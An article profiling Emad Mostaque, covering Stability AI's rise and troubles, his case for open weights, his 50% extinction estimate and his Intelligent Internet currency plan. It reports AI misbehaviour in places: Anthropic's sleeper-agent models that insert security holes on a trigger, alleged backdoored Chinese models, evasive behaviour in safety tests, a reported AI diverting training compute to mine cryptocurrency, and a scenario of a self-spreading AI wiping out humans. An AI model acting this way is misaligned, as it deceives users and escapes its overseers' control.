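# Emad Mostaque's X account on open-source and decentralized AI

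## The account, its author and the promises made at Stability AI

Emad Mostaque is a British entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager. He co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was its chief executive until March 2024. He now runs Intelligent Internet, a company that works on decentralized AI, in which computing, ownership or governance is spread across many parties rather than held by one firm. On X, where he posts as @EMostaque, he argues that developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and forecasts that AI will soon end most paid cognitive work. He also puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 50%.

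Mostaque studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and then worked at hedge funds, trading crude oil and advising governments on the Middle East. In 2020 he and Cyrus Hodes, his co-founder at Stability AI, led a project to gather knowledge about COVID-19 for governments and international agencies. It launched at Stanford University, with the World Bank, UNESCO and the World Health Organization among the participants, but made little further progress.

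In a June 2026 profile, the link-sharing site Digg listed the X account as having about 325,000 followers and sorted 197 of its recent posts by topic. Frontier models, the most capable models available, accounted for 33.9% of the posts. Another 15.2% were about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) will arrive, and 7.1% were about open-source AI. Software sorted the posts, though, and could have put praise for a lab's new free model under frontier models as easily as under open-source AI. The low open-source share is therefore weak evidence that Mostaque has lost interest in the cause, but it does suggest that he now uses the account more to comment on new models than to campaign.

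Mostaque also uses the account to answer critics. When Forbes published a long investigation of him on 4 June 2023, he posted a rebuttal the same day and invited readers to ask about "actually interesting things" instead. That July he posted screenshots to contest a lawsuit filed by Hodes.

### Weights, open weights and open-source AI

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights. During training, software adds random noise to a compressed version of a captioned picture. The model estimates the noise, and the software adjusts every weight slightly to make the next estimate more accurate. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits a typed description remains. The file does not hold the training pictures as image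 files. In a ruling quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works".

Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computer, without paying the developer or telling it what they are making. They can also train the model further on their own pictures, or switch off a filter that blocks nudity. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are on thousands of hard drives, whatever the licence says, whereas a company that sells access over the internet can ban a user or withdraw a faulty model overnight.

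"Open weights" means only that anyone can download a model's weights. Open-source AI in the strict sense also includes the code, enough information about the training data to rebuild the model, and a licence that lets people use it as they like. Mostaque often says "open source" when he means open weights.

Stable Diffusion, released on 22 August 2022, came close to being open source in the strict sense. Its weights and code were public, and its training pictures came from a public index of captioned images on the web. It fell short because its licence banned a list of harmful uses, although it let people build and sell products with the model.

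The model grew out of Latent Diffusion, an academic project that Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann led at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, with help from Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz and under their doctoral supervisor, Björn Ommer. Runway, a video software company, also contributed to the released version, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability AI had not been aware of the work while his group was doing it. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) also carried the remark. It is fair about the method, which the group had published before Stability AI came in, but less fair about the model that people downloaded, since training it took more computing than a university group could easily afford. Rombach, Blattmann, Esser and Lorenz all later went to work for Mostaque.

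### What Mostaque promised, and what came of it

Stability AI's main selling point to investors was its openness. About ten days after the first test release, Malachi Price of the New York investment firm Coatue emailed Mostaque that it was surprising how few AI companies were truly open-source. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) draws on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents to describe how the deal came about. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million weeks earlier, but Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. By the time the deal closed on 19 September 2022, with the venture firm Lightspeed as co-lead, the round had grown to $101 million and the valuation to $1 billion. A typical start-up raising its first "seed" money, by comparison, is valued at about $12 million.

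Stability AI called itself "the world's first community-driven, open-source artificial intelligence (AI) company". Hamann (2024) quotes this description with approval in *Emad Mostaque, the AI Industry’s Robin Hood?* How well the company kept to it depends on the licence. The terms began to tighten while Mostaque was still in charge. In November 2023 the company released a video model and a fast image model for non-commercial use only, and in December it introduced a paid membership for businesses that wanted to use its newer models. It announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024 but had not published the weights when Mostaque left a month later. That week Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted, "Should we acquire Stability and open-source SD3?" Mathews and Garfinkle report that the two companies held talks but did not reach a deal.

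Mostaque's successors published the weights of a smaller version of Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, under a licence that required payment for commercial use. Users objected, and in July the company made the model free to anyone with less than $1 million in yearly revenue. Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, has the same terms. The company kept releasing weights, but late, and under licences that are not open-source in the strict sense the slogan implied, because they charge larger businesses.

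Mostaque's public ambitions went well beyond image generation. At Stability AI's launch party in San Francisco on 17 October 2022, with the Google co-founder Sergey Brin in the room, he told the crowd that "we flipped the world of artificial intelligence" and that "it might be more than that soon". In April 2023 the company released a language model, StableLM, in versions with 3 and 7 billion weights. It said that versions with 15 to 65 billion would follow, but never released them. The largest model in the next family, Stable LM 2, had 12 billion. Other companies, first Meta and later several Chinese labs, made the open language models that came close to the closed ones.

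Projects for poor countries and schools fared worse. Forbes listed a partnership with the government of Malawi among the claims it could not substantiate. In later Forbes reporting quoted by Hamann, a Stability employee said that Mostaque "actually wanted to train AI models for kids in Malawi" and that the idea was not remotely practical. The employee was criticizing Mostaque as a businessman, but the remark is also some evidence that his wish was sincere. Stability AI's product range covers images, video, audio, 3D objects and text, but includes no model for schools. Mostaque took the idea of national models to his next company.

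Some promises were smaller and easier to check. In early 2023 investors wanted Mostaque to raise another large round, and prospective backers asked for the "data room", the confidential documents they inspect before committing. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque's reply was "It'll be ready in two weeks." Two weeks passed without a data room. Mostaque answered that existing and strategic investors who asked for access had received it, and that the others had not because no formal fundraising process had begun. The two accounts can both be true, but his explanation would not have reassured an outsider who had signed a confidentiality agreement and was still waiting.

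Another former employee said Mostaque sometimes told investors he would step down or hire a president to run the company day to day. He did not hire a president, and he stayed for another year.

Stability AI promised little about how it would make money. It gave models away and tried subscriptions and paid access for software developers. A former employee described staff working on a marketing strategy one day and something completely different the next. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for such a young "applied deep tech company" to have a defined business strategy. By the time he left, revenue had reached $5.4 million a month. The company has not listed on a stock market and was still raising private money in August 2026.

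Hamann compares Mostaque to Robin Hood, saying he took investors' money knowing they would probably never get it back and spent it on free tools for the public. The tools were free and very widely used. But the theory assumes Mostaque never meant to make a profit, which is hard to reconcile with the paid memberships and the search for a higher valuation. It would also be a more serious accusation than most of what Forbes published.

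### The Forbes investigation and the reply

In its June 2023 article, Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his education, his company's partnerships and its role in making Stable Diffusion. The article drew on more than 30 sources, including investors and former employees. Forbes reported that Mostaque had claimed a master's degree from Oxford but held a bachelor's. This is the least serious of the accusations, since Oxford converts its bachelor's degrees into master's degrees on request after some years, with no further study.

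The partnership claims matter more because investors heard them. Forbes wrote that Mostaque had named UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners while pitching. According to PetaPixel, three of the four told Forbes that they had no record of any partnership with Stability AI. UNESCO said its only link was a COVID data initiative in the company's early days, long before Stable Diffusion. Mostaque answered in a blog post that the partnerships dated from the 2020 COVID project. That explains where the names came from but not why he used them two years later to pitch an image-generation company, unless the pitch made the dates clear.

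Forbes also reported, citing three former employees, that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, had threatened to cut off Stability AI's access to its processors over millions in unpaid bills. In his published reply, Mostaque conceded "some payment timing issues" that were "resolved by August", evidently August 2022. He described the relationship as a strategic alliance in which AWS had built a rare dedicated computing cluster for the company. The former employee who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle said the company cleared its backlog with AWS only after Coatue and Lightspeed had stepped in, which would be September. Both accounts indicate that Stability AI had fallen behind on payments, but the reported threat rests on three anonymous accounts and has been denied.

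Before the deal closed, Coatue and Lightspeed looked at revenue figures and the Amazon contract, talked to customers and ran a background check on Mostaque. One person with knowledge of the matter told Fortune that Coatue had been helping the company hire and promoting it until a few days before the Forbes story appeared. An investor said that Mostaque kept his distance afterwards.

Several people told Bloomberg in 2023 that Mostaque claimed he was once a secret agent for the British government. When Metz and Bergen asked him by text message about his resignation, he joked that he had "returned to being a secret agent" (*Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, 2024).

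Hodes sued in July 2023. He alleged that Mostaque had persuaded him to sell his 15% stake for $100, in two transactions, the second in May 2022, by leading him to believe the company was nearly worthless. At the company's valuation that autumn, the stake would have been worth $150 million. Mostaque disputed the allegation, and the company called it "seller's remorse". The case has not gone to trial.

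### The money and the resignation

In March 2023, *Stability AI looks to raise funds at $4B valuation* (Roof, Bergen and Miller, 2023) broke the news of the company's next fundraising attempt. Stability AI met several investment firms, including Altimeter and Redpoint, but none would invest at close to that valuation. Mostaque disputes that formal talks about a valuation ever took place.

The company was meanwhile using up its cash. Bloomberg put its spending at $8 million a month in 2023, a figure repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024), which presumed that computing took the largest share. That is $2.6 million more than the later revenue figure of $5.4 million a month, though the two numbers come from different dates. Stability AI had no partner large enough to cover such losses, as OpenAI had in Microsoft and Anthropic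 had in Amazon and Google.

Sri Viswanath, Coatue's representative on the board, had told the company by the end of January 2023 that it should find a new chief executive, less than four months after publicly praising Mostaque's vision. Later that year, Lightspeed complained that the company's recent cash figures did not match what it had heard before. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October because of a conflict over an investment by the chipmaker Intel, according to one person familiar with the matter. On 24 October, it wrote to the company's leadership, calling for Mostaque to resign and the company to seek a buyer. Mostaque stayed, and he told Fortune that he held a majority of the votes and that nobody had a mechanism to remove him.

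Investors could still decline to put in more money, and staff could leave. The head of product, the head of audio and the chief researcher all left. In March 2024 Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz, who had helped make Stable Diffusion, left too. Members of the team founded Black Forest Labs, a rival maker of image generators, that year. Mostaque resigned and gave up his board seat on 23 March, and wrote on X that he was going to work on the concentration of power in AI.

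After Coatue and Lightspeed left Stability AI's board, Fortune found, the remaining directors were Mostaque, two of his own executives and an early investor. That is hard to reconcile with news reports of an ouster and with the claim, repeated in The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*, that the board pushed him out. In SiliconANGLE, the industry analyst Charles King guessed that Mostaque was reacting to pressure to sell to a much larger company. Most likely, nobody could fire him, but hardly anyone would fund the company while he ran it. Mostaque told Fortune that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business", which is consistent with this explanation.

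### Stability AI since 2024

Prem Akkaraju, formerly head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive in June 2024. Sean Parker, once president of Facebook, became executive chairman, and the film director James Cameron joined the board that September. On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced a new round of $76 million, bringing the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million, more than twice what Mostaque had raised in 2022. The company did not disclose a valuation. Coatue invested for the second round in a row, and its co-founder Thomas Laffont, who had been a guest at the 2022 launch party, joined the board.

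The company has narrowed its business to tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment. It has also closed its London office and moved its focus to the United States. Universal Music Group signed an alliance with it in October 2025 to develop AI music tools, and Warner Music Group followed in November. The games publisher Electronic Arts has an agreement to build models on its own catalogue. All three also bought shares in the 2026 round, as did Sony Music, which has no announced partnership. The company still releases models with open weights. Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models launched in May 2026, is free to download, and the company says it trained them entirely on licensed recordings.

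The older image models were trained without such licences, and the lawsuits over them continue. A group of artists sued in January 2023. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued in Britain and in the United States, where it alleges that Stability AI copied about 12 million of its photographs. In April 2026 a federal court let most of Getty's American claims go ahead.

The British case bears more directly on open weights. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British law also forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty argued that the weights were one, wherever the training had happened. In November 2025 Justice Smith rejected this argument because the weights do not contain the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point, limited to early versions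 of the model, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But in December the judge allowed an appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling the question "both novel and important". A win for Getty could expose Stability AI and others who distribute such weights in Britain to liability.

Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with more than $1 billion of debt, but Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt* also reports a rescue plan with $533 million in new equity and the support of most creditors. Getty's appeal was set to be heard by the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November, which prompted Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

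## The case for open weights and the 50% chance of doom

Mostaque expects AI to do much of the work of schools, hospitals and governments. If it does, he argues, a few companies with their own interests should not control it. He also argues that people can check and adapt only models they can inspect, and that capable models will eventually reach everyone. He concludes that the public should have open models of its own, partly for defence. He also puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50%, and it is not obvious that this is consistent with his support for open weights.

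### AI in public services

In spring 2026 Mostaque told the podcast host Shapira, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, that AIs would "run our justice system, teach our kids, manage our health", and that companies with misaligned incentives would not build them right. The argument works even if AI only sorts patients by urgency or checks tax returns. In a December 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, he described a gradual shift in which a "black box" first checks all medical decisions and eventually makes them.

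His complaint about control became more specific in July 2026, when he told Julian Issa of the Beyond Tomorrow podcast that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on frontier models (*AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it*, 2026). He said Anthropic's model Fable had just come back after 18 days offline, at the US government's behest. He asked what would happen if Anthropic disliked someone's opinions and shut them out, or if people one day needed a licence to use a capable AI.

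Open weights solve this problem because the developer cannot recall them, but they do not solve the shortage of chips, which also came up in the interview. A hospital that has a top model's weights but no chips to run it on still depends on whoever rents out the hardware. Governments can also hold a supplier to account without open weights. Medicines regulators read confidential trial data without publishing it, and a health ministry could write inspection rights and guaranteed supply into a contract. Mostaque has little faith in that route and told Shapira that governments "won't know what to do".

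He could also point to his own company's effect on a closed rival. On 1 October 2022, less than six weeks after Stable Diffusion was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed his board about open-source strategy. The email became public in the court case Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Willison (2026) published an extract. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware "before Stability or someone else does". He added that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

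OpenAI published no such model until August 2025, so the email is poor evidence that Stability AI made OpenAI more open. It is still good evidence that Stability AI worried OpenAI's leadership. Altman was considering openness as a way to keep competitors out.

### What people can check

Besides retraining a model on local material, someone with its weights can test it privately as often as they like and watch its internal values change as it runs. They cannot read the training data from the weights file, and they may miss a planted fault.

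In December 2024 Mostaque conceded that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face were the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and that nobody had any idea what was inside them. He cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", published that January. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Mostaque overstated the problem when he said that nobody could detect such poisoning. Anthropic had already reported, in April 2024, that a simple test of a model's internal activity could show when one of these models was about to misbehave. Outsiders need the weights to run that test, which is a reason to publish them, although Anthropic's researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for.

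Mostaque's argument requires open data as well as open weights. Stable Diffusion is the best example. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the index from which the model's training images came. They could do so because the index was public. Outsiders cannot search the training data of Qwen or OpenAI's models in this way. In the December 2024 interview, Mostaque proposed a law requiring transparent data for any AI used for decisions in a regulated industry.

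Most models that people call open would fail that test, including the Chinese ones that Mostaque cites to show how fast capable AI is spreading. In a 2026 debate, Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said there was evidence that Chinese models put security flaws into code for users who say they are Uyghur, and asked, "How do you even tell that?"

### Will capable models spread anyway?

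The gap between open and closed models is small. In spring 2026 Mostaque said that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights matched the best models of the previous summer. In the debate with Yampolskiy, after the July releases, he said a newer Qwen model was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which people were already using that spring. These are his own estimates, and he has a stake in the answer, but they are plausible. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months.

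He also argues that closed weights will leak. He told Shapira that a model is a file anyone can copy, and that security at the labs is so poor that "we must assume" the frontier models are already in North Korea, China and Russia. He offered no evidence for this. Theft by three governments would also differ from publication, since a spy agency has little reason to share what it stole with the public.

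A small gap does not make the spread inevitable, though. The gap is small because a handful of companies choose to publish their weights, and they could stop. Meta did more than any other American company to popularize open-weight language models, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence. If the Chinese labs came to the same view, capable models would spread only as fast as people could steal them or newcomers could train their own. Altman's email also shows one company planning a release because it expected another to make one. Stability AI helped to cause the spread that Mostaque now treats as inevitable.

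The argument from defence has a recent example. When OpenAI models "broke out", as Mostaque put it in the debate, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He said it did so because the closed labs restrict what their public models will do in cybersecurity. Such restrictions hinder defenders as well as attackers. But an attacker can download GLM too, and a lab could give vetted defenders access to its unrestricted model without releasing it to everyone. Mostaque described the result as a race on both sides.

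Misuse of open models is well documented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such images on their own computers with freely downloadable models. Mostaque answered in December 2024 that people use Stable Diffusion for good and for bad, and that such models were inevitable. He often points out that closed models are not secure either, because a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator uses prompts to get around each new model's restrictions within hours. That is a fair point about the restrictions, but the company that runs a closed model can still ban the user and fix the flaw.

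Mostaque has also withheld a model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had built a state-of-the-art speech model but had not released it, because an AI with the voice of someone you trust could talk you into almost anything. In the same answer he said that a wave of manipulative speech AI was coming, but he evidently still thought it worth holding the model back. A cautious lab would defend keeping its weights closed in the same way.

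### The 50% estimate

Mostaque posted "My P(doom) is 50%" on 4 December 2024. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On The Cognitive Revolution later that month, he was asked about the post and said the estimate covered an indefinite period, whereas other people name a year such as 2030 or 2050. The period matters because a 50% chance of doom could mean a constant risk of 6.7% a year over a decade or 0.7% a year over a century.

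Mostaque gave the 50% figure without any condition about which kind of AI gets built. He said the chance of doom was "probably higher" without AI, because people were doing badly at holding the world together by themselves. On that view, 50% is the danger that remains even with AI's help, and stopping AI altogether would make things worse.

By spring 2026 Mostaque had shortened the time span. He told Shapira that he had settled on 50% a couple of years earlier, that the outcomes were "very binary", and that take-off, when AI starts to improve very fast, would come within the next few years. In his main scenario, an AI that can copy itself and spread decides that the only way to prevent a rival AI is to get rid of all humans. He argued that this AI, though built for some other purpose, would try to persist, and he took the evasive behaviour that labs report in their safety tests as an early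 sign. He also mentioned a report that an AI at Alibaba had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training, but said he did not know whether it was true.

An AI that feared rivals would have an understandable motive for killing humans, since only humans build AIs. But it could also seize the chip factories or take over the labs, and Mostaque did not explain why it would choose extermination. His lighter version for general audiences, in which a billion robots get a bad firmware upgrade, does not require a motive.

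In July 2026 he told Issa that the future was "a coin toss right now" between extinction and "infinite abundance". But earlier in the same interview he described futures in which the powerful ration intelligence and own all the robots. Those futures are neither extinction nor abundance. If they are possible, they should have some probability, but an even split between the two extremes gives them none. The 50% seems to be a guess by someone who sees two outcomes and can't tell which is more likely, rather than the result of a calculation.

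In his debate with Yampolskiy, Mostaque called p(doom) shorthand for how worried he was and "more a conversation starter than anything", because there was no real way to quantify it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

Mostaque's figure is hard to compare with other people's. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that people define doom differently and often give no time span. Several figures circulated again in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly gave his own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some of them. A month later Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, arrived at the same 50% as Mostaque, as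 he explained in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

| Who | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | A very bad outcome; definitions vary |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | AI wipes out humanity, no time limit |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within 10 years of building powerful AI |
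| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power within 100 years |

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also gave a figure of 50%, but his covered more than extinction. He put the chance that most people would die within those ten years at only about 20%. Mostaque's 50% is for extinction alone, so he is considerably more pessimistic than Christiano was. Mostaque's estimate is also well above those of most of the industry, and he finds even their lower numbers shocking. He often calls a risk of 15 to 20% Russian roulette.

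### Should someone who expects doom publish weights?

In their debate, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told Mostaque that it made very little sense to put the chance of doom at 50% and then give "every psychopath access to the cutting-edge intelligence weapon". Open code makes a printer driver safer because many people can find its faults, but Yampolskiy argued that this does not apply to an independent agent that nobody understands or controls.

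"I think I would agree with that, actually," Mostaque replied. "But then on the flip side, it's coming anyway." The host, Brian Keating, then asked him to choose between a button that would permanently pause all frontier training worldwide and one that would release the weights of every frontier model to the public. Mostaque said he would "definitely" choose the pause.

This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because he has not asked for every model to be open. In December 2024 he agreed with a summary of his position as open models for everyday use and controlled access to the most advanced ones. He wanted open models for health, education and government, and thought existing models were good enough for those jobs. The pause is therefore also consistent with his remark that the world would be worse off without AI, since it would leave today's AI in place. When Yampolskiy asked whether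 Intelligent Internet's products were general superintelligences or narrow tools, Mostaque said they were narrow tools. Yampolskiy replied "God bless you" and raised no further objection.

Mostaque thinks models short of the frontier can also be dangerous, which complicates his case for open weights. He told Shapira that take-off required only a small model like the 27-billion-weight Qwen, combined with others and given a lasting memory. He said an AI needs only to be competent and persuasive to do terrible damage, and "I think we're pretty much there". If so, a model good enough to run a clinic may also be good enough to be dangerous. His remedy is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a medical model learns only what a doctor learns. That should help, but people can retrain open weights on whatever was left out, or paste it into the prompt. He admitted that a model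 able to read millions of words at once could "figure out just about anything".

In December 2024 he also raised the possibility of AI running out of control, and said he was probably less concerned about the big labs than about decentralized projects, where he thought things could move very quickly. He made an exception for labs that work with the defence industry. His example of the risk was an AI agent that could obtain its own computing power. Worrying more about decentralized projects is awkward for an advocate of decentralized AI, and it is a reason to be careful about which models are released.

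Even the button he chose would not keep dangerous models out of the public's hands. He said open models would catch up with a frozen frontier, and he described the present level of capability as "already competent and dangerous". Everyone would therefore end up with something like today's best models under either button. The pause would delay this and limit how capable the models could become. Those are large benefits if the worst danger lies in future models, but they do not address Yampolskiy's worry about the present ones.

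The case for open weights therefore depends mostly on the claim that "it's coming anyway." If someone else will publish an equally capable model next month, a developer who publishes today brings the danger forward by a month and may help some defenders. If nobody else will, the developer is responsible for all of the added risk, and a 50% chance of doom becomes a strong reason to keep the weights private. The claim can also be true of some models and not others, because a small medical model is easy to reproduce, while the largest frontier models need a vast number of chips. Mostaque accepted in the debate that governments might regulate the very largest training runs, or that somebody might persuade investors such as SoftBank to stop paying for them. He could therefore support publishing models that are easy to reproduce and withholding the largest ones, which is close to what he says he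 wants, but he could not then use inevitability to defend every release.

### From the pause letter to "too late"

Mostaque has asked for a pause before. In March 2023, while running Stability AI, he signed the open letter that called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. He told Shapira that he had wanted a break and more public discussion. Stability AI released a language model the following month, but it was far weaker than GPT-4, so the release did not breach the letter's terms. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

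By December 2024 he thought it was too late for a pause. The largest companies in the world had become AI companies, and he expected the incoming American administration to go at full speed, so no other country could risk holding back. In spring 2026 he told Shapira that a treaty with an off switch would be valuable, but that nobody would sign it. In the debate he added a technical reason why a pause would not work. The proposals he remembered capped training compute at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and he said current frontier models used less than that because developers had learned to do more with less.

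That is a good argument against a fixed limit, but a treaty could lower the limit as methods improve. The political argument is a forecast, and Mostaque is not always so sure of it. When Keating said in the debate that he saw no path to global regulation, Mostaque reminded him of the agreements on biological and nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy thought people would accept a ban once they understood that their lives depended on it.

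With a pause ruled out, Mostaque has put his effort into the Intelligent Internet plan, which would give every person an open AI assistant and every government an open adviser. Shapira asked him what p(doom) would be if everyone in the world backed it. Mostaque said it would be lower, but that it was "tough to see it go below thirty, forty percent". A fall from 50% to that range would remove between a fifth and two fifths of the risk. That would be worth an enormous effort, though the numbers are not so exact. But his answer implies that most of the danger comes from powerful AIs that other people build, which the plan does not control. Mostaque told Shapira that there was not much anyone could do about those now. He prefers the plan to a treaty because he thinks it can happen, but his 30 to 40% assumes that everyone supports it, which seems no more likely than a treaty.

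## Decentralized AI from Schelling AI to Intelligent Internet

When Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024, he posted on X that more centralized AI was not going to beat centralized AI. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*, he used himself as an example, saying his shares gave him too much power over the company, and said AI needed "more transparent and distributed governance". Resigning did not in itself transfer those shares, and a founder who only wanted to share power could have given away votes and kept the job.

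Five days later he gave the entrepreneur and podcast host Peter Diamandis a more personal reason, in *Why I’m Leaving My Company Immediately (Stability AI)* (2024). He said he was good at research and strategy, but not at running operations or managing staff. He also said only one or two years were left before centralized AI became the entrenched default. The two years ended in March 2026, and by July he was describing the frontier as a duopoly.

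AI can be decentralized in its computing, its ownership or its governance, and each can happen without the others. Google runs AI in data centres on several continents, but it alone owns them and decides what they do. Stable Diffusion spread the computing widely, since anyone could run a copy, but one man held most of the votes at the company behind it. Mostaque's resignation post was about governance. NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* reports that Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor at the university, suspected the real worry was closed models. Open weights would fix that worry without changing who runs any company.

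### Schelling AI

Mostaque first called his new project Schelling AI, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it. For example, when Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk beforehand, many chose Grand Central Station at noon.

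In a 2024 interview with The Sequence, a newsletter about AI, Mostaque said people sometimes call Bitcoin a Schelling point. He expected billions of robots and trillions of AI agents to need a similar way to coordinate, and to pay each other, since agents are unlikely to have bank accounts. He was impressed by how much hardware Bitcoin had attracted, and put its electricity use at 160 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 350 for all the world's data centres. He thought a currency with the right incentives might pay for public AI in the same way.

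He wanted Schelling AI to offer "universal basic intelligence to everyone" and to be "communally owned and governed". He was less ambitious about computing, saying that training whole models on scattered machines would "always lag behind centralised clusters" and that he now preferred the word "distributed" to "decentralised". Large companies would train the base models, as Meta had trained Llama, and communities would adapt them for uses such as Bulgarian cancer research. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the alternative to centralized AI depend on models that centralized companies choose to give away.

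He has been right about the lag so far. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange weight adjustments after every step, which needs far faster connections than the internet offers. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion weights across three continents. In March 2026 a project on the crypto network Bittensor released a model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet by participants with data-centre chips. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text), that run took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta used about 80 times as many for its largest Llama model in 2024.

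By December 2024 the project had become Intelligent Internet, with the new currency still in the plan. Mostaque later told Shapira that the name referred to "endpoint infrastructure", by which he meant the AI agents closest to each user.

### The currency, the agents and the data

Mostaque's *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, published in July 2025, has four steps: a "Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", a personal AI for every human, a way for those AIs to work together, and open datasets to build them on. His *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, published the same month, describes the engineering.

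In Bitcoin, computers race to solve a puzzle that has no other use. The winner adds the next block of payments to the shared ledger and receives new coins. Mostaque replaces the race with a vote among twelve "national champions", organizations with large computing clusters, which he now usually calls state champions. They take turns proposing a block, and each block must include a receipt for useful work, which he calls "proof of benefit". The work can be answering users' requests, training models, cleaning data or coordinating agents. Each champion deposits coins, called its stake, as a guarantee. Once champions with two-thirds of the total stake have signed the block, it is final and new Foundation Coins are created. A champion that cheats loses its licence and part of its stake.

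Mostaque writes that the reward, initially 50 coins a block, halves twice as fast as Bitcoin's, so that many people can own coins before better hardware widens inequality. But by his own numbers, the reward halves every two "epochs" of 105,000 blocks, or every 210,000 blocks, exactly as in Bitcoin. He also expects more than 99% of the 21 million coins to exist after about twelve years. That would take seven halving periods and require a new block roughly every four minutes instead of Bitcoin's ten, but he does not specify a block time. In any case, the early coins would go first to the twelve founding champions, which fits poorly with his aim of spreading ownership.

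Each person gets one AI agent and a "non-custodial" wallet, meaning only its owner holds the key. Mostaque contrasted this with ChatGPT when he spoke to Shapira, saying the New York Times could obtain a user's chats through its lawsuit. The agent keeps private information on the user's device. It can also call a closed model if the user has an account with the company that sells it.

For bigger jobs the agents use a protocol called Common Ground, which keeps a record of every step. A "partner" agent turns the user's request into a plan, "principal" agents manage parts of it, and short-lived "associates" do the individual tasks and submit their work for review.

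Software also reduces each dataset to a short digital fingerprint and stores it on the ledger with details of the dataset's licence. Anyone who downloads the data can recompute the fingerprint to check whether somebody has changed the data. This would help with the planted faults that worry Mostaque in Chinese models, but a matching fingerprint only proves that the data hasn't changed since it was recorded, not that it was good to begin with. Owners of sensitive data can publish the fingerprint and keep the data private, but outsiders then have to trust the network's own checks.

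### Who judges the benefit and who buys the coins

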